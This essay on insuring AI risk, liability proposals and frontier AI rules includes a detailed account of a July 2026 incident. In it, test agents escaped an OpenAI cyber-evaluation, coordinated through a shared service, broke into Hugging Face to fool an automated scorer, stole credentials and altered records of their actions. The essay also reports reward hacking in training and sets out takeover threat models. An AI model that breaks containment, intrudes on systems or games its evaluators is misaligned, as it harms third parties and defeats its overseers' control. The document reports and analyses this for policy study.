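Insurers have had a century to learn what car crashes cost, but only a few years to learn what artificial intelligence failures cost. For most of those years they covered these failures unintentionally. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, unless the policy excludes the cause. If a robot running AI software hit a visitor to a factory, the owner could claim just as if a forklift driver had done it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the AI risk insurers carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

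American insurers covered terrorism in the same silent way until September 2001, then withdrew within months. They have also begun to withdraw from AI, though more slowly, and some are selling new cover at the same time.

### Writing AI out of policies

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told officials in Illinois that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase. Berkley's exclusion, the broadest of the three, is written for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any claim attributable to the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents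 Are the Decision-Makers*. In theory, directors could lose their cover because a supplier had used a chatbot to prepare the figures they published.

The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for American insurers, followed with three optional exclusions dated January 2026, which are described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An insurer that attaches the first to a general liability policy no longer pays for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) that arises out of generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any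 system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". That probably includes the predictive text on a phone. Such a broad definition may hurt insurers, because courts read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made for such exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But these approvals give little indication of how many customers have an exclusion in their policies. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped to write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were using them. In August a trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, described insurers as moving from "discussing to implementing"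 exclusions.

Since July 2026, when agents developed by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the insurance market has moved both toward excluding AI and toward covering it. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer insisted on doing so. Then the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American firms that use agents, on sale from 1 January 2027. It covers, among other things, an agent that exceeds its authority or sends money to the wrong place, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Exclusions were already spreading before the break-in, so it is hard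 to tell how much it changed.

Victims of such an attack are more likely to be covered than the companies that run the agents. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a law firm that represents policyholders, most cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or an AI gained it, and insurers had not widely added AI exclusions to them by late 2026. Erin Kenneally is more pessimistic. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), she says that most firms have bought no AI policy and many have lost their silent cover. Her company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in cover.

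### Errors that insurers can price

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its main concern was drift, the decline in a model's accuracy when conditions no longer match its training data. For example, a bank's model might miss 2 per cent of fraudulent payments in tests, and the insurer might agree to pay if the rate rose above 4 per cent. Munich Re now offers limits of up to $50 million. Armilla, whose cover is backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company entered the market in 2025.

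Specialist insurers test AI systems to make up for the lack of past claims. A chatbot can answer 10,000 test questions overnight, so an insurer can estimate how often it invents an answer without waiting years for lawsuits. The resulting estimate is close to Knight's proportion of burst champagne bottles. Testing works less well for an agent that meets situations the test did not include, or for a model that its developer replaces a few months later.

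Past claims would be a poor guide to future losses from AI. American lawyers cite a study by the broker Gallagher, which found almost eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, and more than twice as many as in 2024. Most of the litigation so far concerns copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders, so it is little help in estimating the harm an AI agent might do to a hospital.

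Insurers also have to decide what caused a loss, since different policies cover different causes. Suppose an AI program that takes notes for a doctor invents a detail, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the doctor's malpractice insurer should pay. If the program filled in the prescription by itself, it is less clear that anyone performed a professional service badly. A company whose AI agent attacks a stranger may have to show that it committed a wrongful act before its own insurer will pay, though a defendant would normally deny this. Insurers can also refuse to cover intentional harm, and no court has settled whether an agent's apparently deliberate attack counts as intended by its owner.

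How much an insurer owes depends on the number of events as well as their cause. Suppose a thousand agents in an attack each do $10,000 of damage, and the customer must cover the first $25,000 of damage from each event. The insurer owes $9,975,000 if a court treats the attack as one event, and nothing if the court finds a thousand events.

Insurers met most of these problems in the 2010s with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies claimed for the damage under property policies that did not mention hacking. By 2020 Lloyd's required its insurers to state whether such policies covered cyberattacks, and a separate market for cyber insurance grew alongside the exclusions. The AI exclusions seem to be following the same course, which makes them weak evidence for Beck. Lam says that an insurer who could not exclude a risk might refuse the customer. On this view, an exclusion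 can help create a market, because insurers can sell AI cover separately only once customers no longer get it free. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers reward customers who manage AI well, which also assumes that insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones.

### One model, many customers

Some losses may not become easier to insure as the market matures. Take 10,000 firms that each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 130, so $130 million is almost always enough. If all the firms use the same model, and the 1 per cent is the chance that it fails for everyone at once, the insurer will have no claims in most years but a 1 per cent chance each year of $10 billion in claims. The average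 loss per firm is $10,000 a year in both cases, so an insurer that looked only at averages would charge the same premium and go bankrupt when the shared model failed.

Real portfolios lie somewhere in between. A few companies supply the models on which many products run, but customers use them for different tasks, with their own checks, and a fault that ruins a legal brief may not affect a warehouse. An insurer may not know which customers depend on which model, since a firm may buy software without asking which model it uses, whereas an insurer of terrorism can at least count the buildings near a likely target.

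Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The only problem they found that was new to insurers was dependence on the same few models. Other losses were old ones with a new cause, or called for better security before anyone insured them. The comparison uses what insurers advertise and file publicly, so a loss counted as covered may still be disputed. They also cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price a mistake by a model's supplier that affected many customers at once.

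The failure of a widely used AI model is the insurance risk closest to Beck's hazards, because nobody has the data to say how often such a model will fail everywhere on the same day. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, whose probability and impact nobody can calculate. But insurers also face widely shared flaws in ordinary software, and they cap each policy to limit what they could owe. Exclusions for most commercial AI losses therefore seem to reflect a young market, while exclusions for failures of a shared model reflect a shortage of both knowledge and capital. The published record does not show which shortage matters more.

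### "Capacity or expertise"

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have little insurance for their size. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is less than American insurers provide for one nuclear site. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to cover claims, and its competitor Anthropic was using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurance firm, says the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has reason to describe demand as strong because he sells such cover, but Munich Re's $50 million limit suggests he is right about the supply.

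Anthropic published the registration document for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every conceivable risk in such documents, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for failing to disclose one, so the warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, the wording distinguishes two reasons why a hazard may be uninsurable, a shortage of capital and a shortage of knowledge, which Beck tended to merge.

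A developer can pay for ordinary losses itself. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it could pay a few billion dollars in damages without insurance, as large companies often do. But a catastrophe could cause damage worth many times what the company owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Such a defendant has too little reason to be careful, because it does not bear the part of the damage it cannot pay.

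Suppose that experts put the chance that a new model will help to cause a disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 100,000. If the law values each life at $10 million, the damage is $10 trillion and the expected damage is $100 million. A developer that owns $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It would refuse to spend $2 million on a precaution that removed the danger entirely, although the precaution would be worth fifty times its price to everyone else. (All these figures are invented.)

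Private insurers cannot close this gap, because the damage is about fourteen times the capital of all the world's reinsurers. If the law required the developer to buy $500 million of cover, the insurer's expected loss from the disaster would be $5,000. The insurer would charge far more than that for tying up its capital, but making the model safer would hardly reduce the extra charge.

### Paying before the disaster

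The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. When a model does a small amount of harm in a way that suggests it could have done much more, a jury would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. These damages would reflect the risk of the larger disaster, for which nobody could collect compensation if it happened.

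In the example, ordinary liability leaves out $99 million of the expected damage. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind, such as an agent escaping from a test and doing $2 million of damage. If a court awarded $9.9 billion after each such accident, the developer's expected costs would rise by $99 million. A developer with $100 billion could pay the award, so it would have a reason to buy any precaution worth its price.

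*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), a paper by an independent researcher, raises four objections. The award would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Minor accidents that indicate a coming catastrophe may be hard to find. Juries would estimate the connection between such accidents and a catastrophe inconsistently, and without much of the relevant information. Finally, a company might decide that it is safer to invest in good lawyers than in making its models safe.

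The constitutional objection is serious, because the $9.9 billion in the example is almost 5,000 times the victim's compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be lawful. Weil's supporters could point to a 1993 case in which the court upheld $10 million of punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because of the harm that the defendant's scheme might have done. The objection about indicators is weaker than when Trout made it, because AI agents have since broken into real companies during tests. But an enormous penalty for a small accident would encourage developers to hide such accidents, much as low compensation gave British farmers a reason to hide sick cows.

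Trout would require anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power to join a government programme and pay a fee in advance for each training run. In return, the state would take over liability for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. The fee would equal the expected damage, which is $100 million in the example. The state does not need to keep $10 trillion in reserve, because it can tax and borrow after a disaster. Trout expects a fee to send developers a clearer signal than the distant possibility of a huge damages award.

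| In the example | What the developer pays | Its expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Up to $100 billion after the disaster | $1 million |
| Compulsory cover of $500 million | A premium, and then everything else it owns | About $1 million, plus the insurer's charge for capital |
| Weil's punitive damages | $9.9 billion after each minor accident | About $100 million |
| Trout's fee | $100 million before training | $100 million |

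Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, compares AI with nuclear power and argues that Congress should make developers clearly liable and require them to insure, because insurers then have a reason to study the hazard and demand precautions. American nuclear insurers inspect the sites they cover and charge more for those with poor ratings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that these ratings agree fairly well with regulators' own reports. It adds that policy limits protect nuclear insurers from truly catastrophic losses, so their inspections are better evidence that insurers can encourage good practice than that they can price a disaster.

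*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes three layers of compensation for AI disasters, with insurers paying first, developers together paying next and the state paying the rest. It says that the nuclear version of this scheme has earned the American government a modest profit. But the nuclear law leaves the third layer to a later decision by Congress, so the precedent is less complete than the proposal suggests. If six AI developers each pledged $20 billion, their pool would be more than seven times what American reactor owners have pledged. However, a disaster caused by one developer's model might destroy the value of the other five companies, just as the accident at Fukushima cost every Japanese reactor owner its nuclear income.

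An AI accident is also harder to define than a release of radiation from a licensed site. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover to require. If terrorists made a pathogen using a chatbot's advice and a textbook, the developer, its insurer and the state would each have reason to describe the cause differently.

### Who estimates the danger

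Unlike the premium for the lone reactor, Trout's fee includes no charge for capital, so it depends completely on the estimated probability of disaster, and any error in that estimate changes the fee in proportion. If the chance of disaster in the example is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the correct fee is $1 billion, and if it is 1 in a million, $10 million. Experts on AI disagree about the probability by at least this much.

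Trout wants to obtain the estimate from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know most about their models but also have most reason to understate the danger. He would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how others will answer it. Experts earn most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 per cent of them put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 10,000, and the group had predicted that only 10 per cent would, those 30 per cent earn a bonus. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect others to share it, so each expert has reason to expect their honest answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

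Trout proposes excluding a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, ensuring that most of the experts are independent, and fining anyone who colludes. He concedes that the method needs more testing. It is weak here because it rewards experts for reporting what they believe and never checks those beliefs against events. If none of them has thought of how the disaster will happen, they can all be honest and wrong, as chemists in 1930 would have been about CFCs. The method gives the state a price without overcoming the ignorance that Beck had in mind.

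He also criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees, which the government calculated from a plant's power output, so an operator could lower them only by building a smaller reactor. However, he recommends basing his own fee on computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. Unless the survey also distinguishes between developers, a careful company and a careless one would pay the same for models of the same size.

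Part of the money would go back into safety research, with the state topping up developers' contributions to each project. To set a project's total funding, the state would take the square root of each contribution, add the roots and square the sum. A project to which four developers gave $1 million each would receive $16 million, of which the state would pay $12 million. A project to which one developer gave $4 million would receive no public money. The formula favours research that many companies find useful, though they may also agree on research that is merely convenient.

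Trout acknowledges in a footnote that the state, too, is judgment-proof if a disaster destroys it. After human extinction there would be nobody to pay or receive compensation, so the fee would be a tax on danger rather than insurance. The tax could still make developers more careful, but it would be enormous. At $10 million a life, the death of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, so a developer would owe $800 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of it, about six times what Anthropic has on hand. A fee of that size would work as a ban. If a survey put the chance at 1 in 100 million, the fee would fall to $800 million, which the largest developers could pay.

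## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents: accident, attack or neither

Weil's punitive damages depend on small accidents that could easily have been much worse, and American courts now have one to consider. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The models escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and nobody there knew about the break-in until a week after it ended.

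The two fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one itself, and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), comes from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI. The AI agents in the test wrote down their reasoning as they worked. Statements here that an agent wanted or believed something are shorthand for what its written reasoning and actions suggest.

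### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full ability. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

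The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate and ran each one in a separate compartment, but they all fetched software from one shared service. On 8 July some agents found that they could leave messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

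Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had found each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated answers would have passed.

The agents tried to fool the scorer, and their search for clues about it led them to Hugging Face. Some Hugging Face users' login details were exposed online. On 11 July agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI, they had by then copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's statement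 that the only customer content they had reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. Beck is unlikely to have called this a catastrophe.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble had started in May, during training, when one agent needed a file it could not access and left a note in the shared service asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

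On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. The next day staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the first one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, but each flight had returned safely, and they gradually came to accept the damage. OpenAI's staff had much less time to get used to their agents' misbehaviour, but they too treated each sign of it as a separate technical fault to repair.

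OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in almost by chance. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI wrote to it as a worried customer. On 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an unknown attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

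Several parties had made the break-in possible, and most of them have a reasonable excuse.

| Party | Its part | What it can say for itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed the safeguards, connected the agents to a shared service, missed the warnings | It had to test the models' full ability, and the agents used flaws nobody knew about |
| Designers of ExploitGym | Included tasks that were probably impossible | They had said that some might be, and it is hard to tell in advance |
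| JFrog, the supplier of the shared service | Sold software with undiscovered flaws | It did not build the service to keep users apart, and worked on repairs once OpenAI told it |
| Hugging Face | Had two flaws in the system that processes datasets | It was the victim, and stopped the attack itself |
| American regulators | Did not examine the test beforehand | No law required OpenAI to ask them |

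### Who has to answer

The July 2026 break-in looks like the opposite of organized irresponsibility. In Altenstadt, none of the four glassworks could be singled out as the culprit, but here OpenAI alone ran the agents, chose the test and decided to restart it. It disclosed its part within a day of finding out, then published a 37-page account and let outsiders read the agents' records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so no court will have to ask whether something else caused the damage, as it would with headaches near a factory.

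But OpenAI also decided how much to publish about its own failure. It chose the period that the outside investigators could examine, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from their text. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, and say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. But they admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access as American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary.

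Other companies had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Google also disclosed unauthorised access during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

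Public officials reacted quickly. Fifteen states demanded explanations from OpenAI in a campaign that Iowa's attorney general announced on 3 August, and Alabama followed with a subpoena. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, but its investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

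The first lawsuit came from a party that the agents had not harmed directly. After Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it, Tyler Whitmer, who runs a small legal charity called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, decided that "somebody" had to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The charity sued OpenAI on 29 September. It has to persuade the court that it has the right to sue, and argues that it spent its own staff time and money on the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

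The charity relies partly on a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the most obvious way to avoid blame, but the charity must still show that OpenAI broke into the computers "knowingly" or caused someone else to do so.

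Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. His suit also cites a breach of an Australian government website that held health information. California sued as well on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, and had made 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the figures.

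California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, roughly what the computing for the outside investigation cost. A court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement to the public separately. The state also wants an order regulating how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company than the money.

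OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An Altenstadt glassmaker could have made the same complaint with better reason, because his neighbours' fluoride mixed with his in the same air, whereas Google's agents contributed nothing to the damage at Hugging Face.

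Beck's concept therefore describes OpenAI before 20 July better than it describes events since. Several teams each knew part of what was happening, nobody was responsible for putting the parts together, and the agents carried on. Afterwards, there was an identifiable party to blame. Whether anyone will have to pay depends on court proceedings that have barely begun, and OpenAI still holds most of the evidence about the other incidents.

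### Neither a side effect nor a plot

Beck separated side effects from intentional catastrophes by what the people responsible wanted. OpenAI's staff wanted a test result, so for them the break-in was a side effect. California claims it was foreseeable, but a foreseeable harm can still be a side effect, just as a factory owner who knows about his dust doesn't run the factory to produce it. If California is right, though, "accident" is misleading if it suggests bad luck.

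The agents, however, broke in as a step in a plan. Philosophers distinguish harm that someone uses as a means from harm that someone merely foresees. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may know that people next door will die, but he would be glad if they escaped. A pilot who bombs the houses to frighten a government needs the people to be there. The agents needed to get into Hugging Face because the information they wanted was supposed to be there. Any trouble this caused the company's staff was incidental, but the break-in itself was intentional, just as courts treat burglary as intentional even when the burglar doesn't aim to distress his victim.

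The outside investigators later contradicted Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". They used software to review the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60. In a smaller sample, agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it", and another refused to take part, but no agent tried to alert a human. One agent asked the others whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

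This evidence has weaknesses. The investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, do much of the reading, and they did not check the classification of motives in detail. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what produces a model's behaviour. And many people would deny that a program can intend anything.

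For Beck's purposes, though, it is enough to ask whether the danger responds to defences. A steam leak does not adapt when an engineer closes the valve. OpenAI closed the agents' route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July they had found another. A saboteur would behave this way, but nobody had sent one. The break-in seems to be a third kind of harm, a side effect of people's decisions that behaves like an attack on them.

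OpenAI's account of the training helps explain how a developer can unintentionally encourage behaviour like this and later have to contain it. Models earn a reward when they complete a task, and some completed tasks in ways the designers had not foreseen. One model was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that such shortcuts and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on.

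This kind of danger is in one respect easier to study than terrorism, because a developer can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times. OpenAI did this after the incident and found that its agents were over a hundred times less likely to break into surrounding systems when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers use. A developer could in theory estimate a steady rate of misbehaviour across many agents, as insurers do for burglary.

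The agents' cooperation makes such a rate harder to use. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of a test. The chance that at least one will find it is 63 per cent, whether or not they can communicate. If they cannot, about one will escape on average. If they share a message board, every agent can use what one discovers. The rate for a single agent is correct in both cases but is of very little use for predicting the size of the second event. Something like this happened on 11 July, when more than 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. Insurers face the same difficulty when thousands of customers depend on one model.

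### Takeover and accumulation

The break-in resembles the beginning of the scenario that some AI researchers fear most. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable system would probably seek resources and freedom from interference, because these are useful for almost any final goal. It might behave well as long as people could still switch it off. In a report first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later raised this to more than 10 per cent.

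The July evidence supports part of the argument. Nobody gave the agents any goal beyond passing a test, yet 66 of the 100 sampled showed a general interest in acquiring credentials or shared computing facilities. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent's notes describe "generic capabilities" as useful for its peers. An agent running short of its allotted computing handed its research to another with much more left, so a project could outlast the agent that started it.

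Other findings fit the scenario less well. Bostrom's argument suggests that a system will protect itself, but many agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn something about the scorer. This is not entirely reassuring, because the agents, mostly copies of the same model with different tasks, cooperated almost at once, and some people hope that AI systems with separate interests would keep each other in check. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer, but the investigators found only weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. The attack faded after most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs.

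Whether an AI system's aims outlast its task seems to matter most for the takeover argument. In July the aims were limited, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. Neither report shows what the same models would do with a goal that took years, and the investigators say OpenAI's terms excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

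Other writers expect no single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover, with an accumulative one. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of human influence that could happen even if every AI system did as its owner asked. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need their labour and taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, officials and managers could neglect the public's wishes more easily.

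Beck's original theory fits harm that accumulates much better than it fits a takeover. Accumulating harm has many contributors, most of them acting lawfully, and each contribution looks tolerable by itself, like the emissions that Beck called "legalized normal poisoning". A court would have difficulty dealing with such harm, because nobody suing over a gradual decline in the bargaining power of office workers could hope to trace it to one model. The Hugging Face case, by contrast, has a date, a victim and a record of thousands of actions. Organized irresponsibility is therefore a greater worry for the slow scenarios than for the break-in, which has produced all the lawsuits.

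The two scenarios are also less separate than they look. If California's figure of more than 80 incidents is right, most of them did little damage, and a company can get used to such incidents. The state alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. The delay did not matter much that time, but a developer that came to accept such delays would be poorly placed to stop a more capable model that attempted something like Bostrom's scenario. Accumulated carelessness could therefore make a takeover possible. The incidents have also prompted caution, since they led OpenAI to suspend some of its training.

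### Beck on artificial intelligence

Beck mentioned artificial intelligence in his 2006 London lecture, in connection with terrorism. He said that genetic engineering, communications technology and artificial intelligence were being combined and together undermined the state's monopoly on the means of violence. He thought that unless governments soon acted internationally, they would make an individualization of war possible. Wars had required armies, which usually only states could afford, but he feared that a few people, or even one, might become able to do comparable harm.

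Beck made the remark in passing and offered no evidence about AI for it. OpenAI now makes a similar forecast. It expects hostile groups to adopt collectives of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, and regards this as a credible threat in the near term. The break-in shows that such a collective can break into a well-defended company without anyone directing it. But it is weaker evidence for Beck's point about individuals, because tens of thousands of agents ran, some for days, on the computers of one of the richest AI companies in the world. Very few terrorists could pay for that at present, though prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly.

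Beck also assumed that somebody would be using the weapon. He worried about technology in the hands of a person with a grievance, and his distinction between side effects and intentional catastrophes always places the intention in a human being. It doesn't obviously cover a company whose own test attacks a stranger. The remark is more useful for thinking about deliberate use of such agents. KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but those agents were mainly focused on a scorer and hardly tried to hide from people. Someone who directed similar agents against a hospital or a bank would presumably tell them to hide.

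## Rules for frontier AI: who defines the risk and who may object

OpenAI ran the test that ended at Hugging Face under safety rules it had written itself. Other frontier developers also write their own rules, and legislators have so far mostly required companies to publish and follow them. Beck's four groups of questions about relations of definition, which embarrass the British agriculture ministry, therefore apply to AI companies with little change.

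California's SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Beck's question | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines what is hazardous? | The law defines a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident), and developers choose their own thresholds | A voluntary code names four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation), and developers define danger levels for each |
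| Who can demand evidence? | Developers must send the state reports of serious incidents and summaries of their own risk assessments | The Commission can demand documents and test models itself |
| What counts as proof? | The developer's own tests and reasoning | The same, but the Commission can reject them |
| Who compensates? | Victims have to sue | Victims have to sue, with an easier burden of proof for people whom defective software has injured |

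### The companies' own limits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions and may relax the requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

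In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the February 2026 rewrite, it dropped this promise and separated its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

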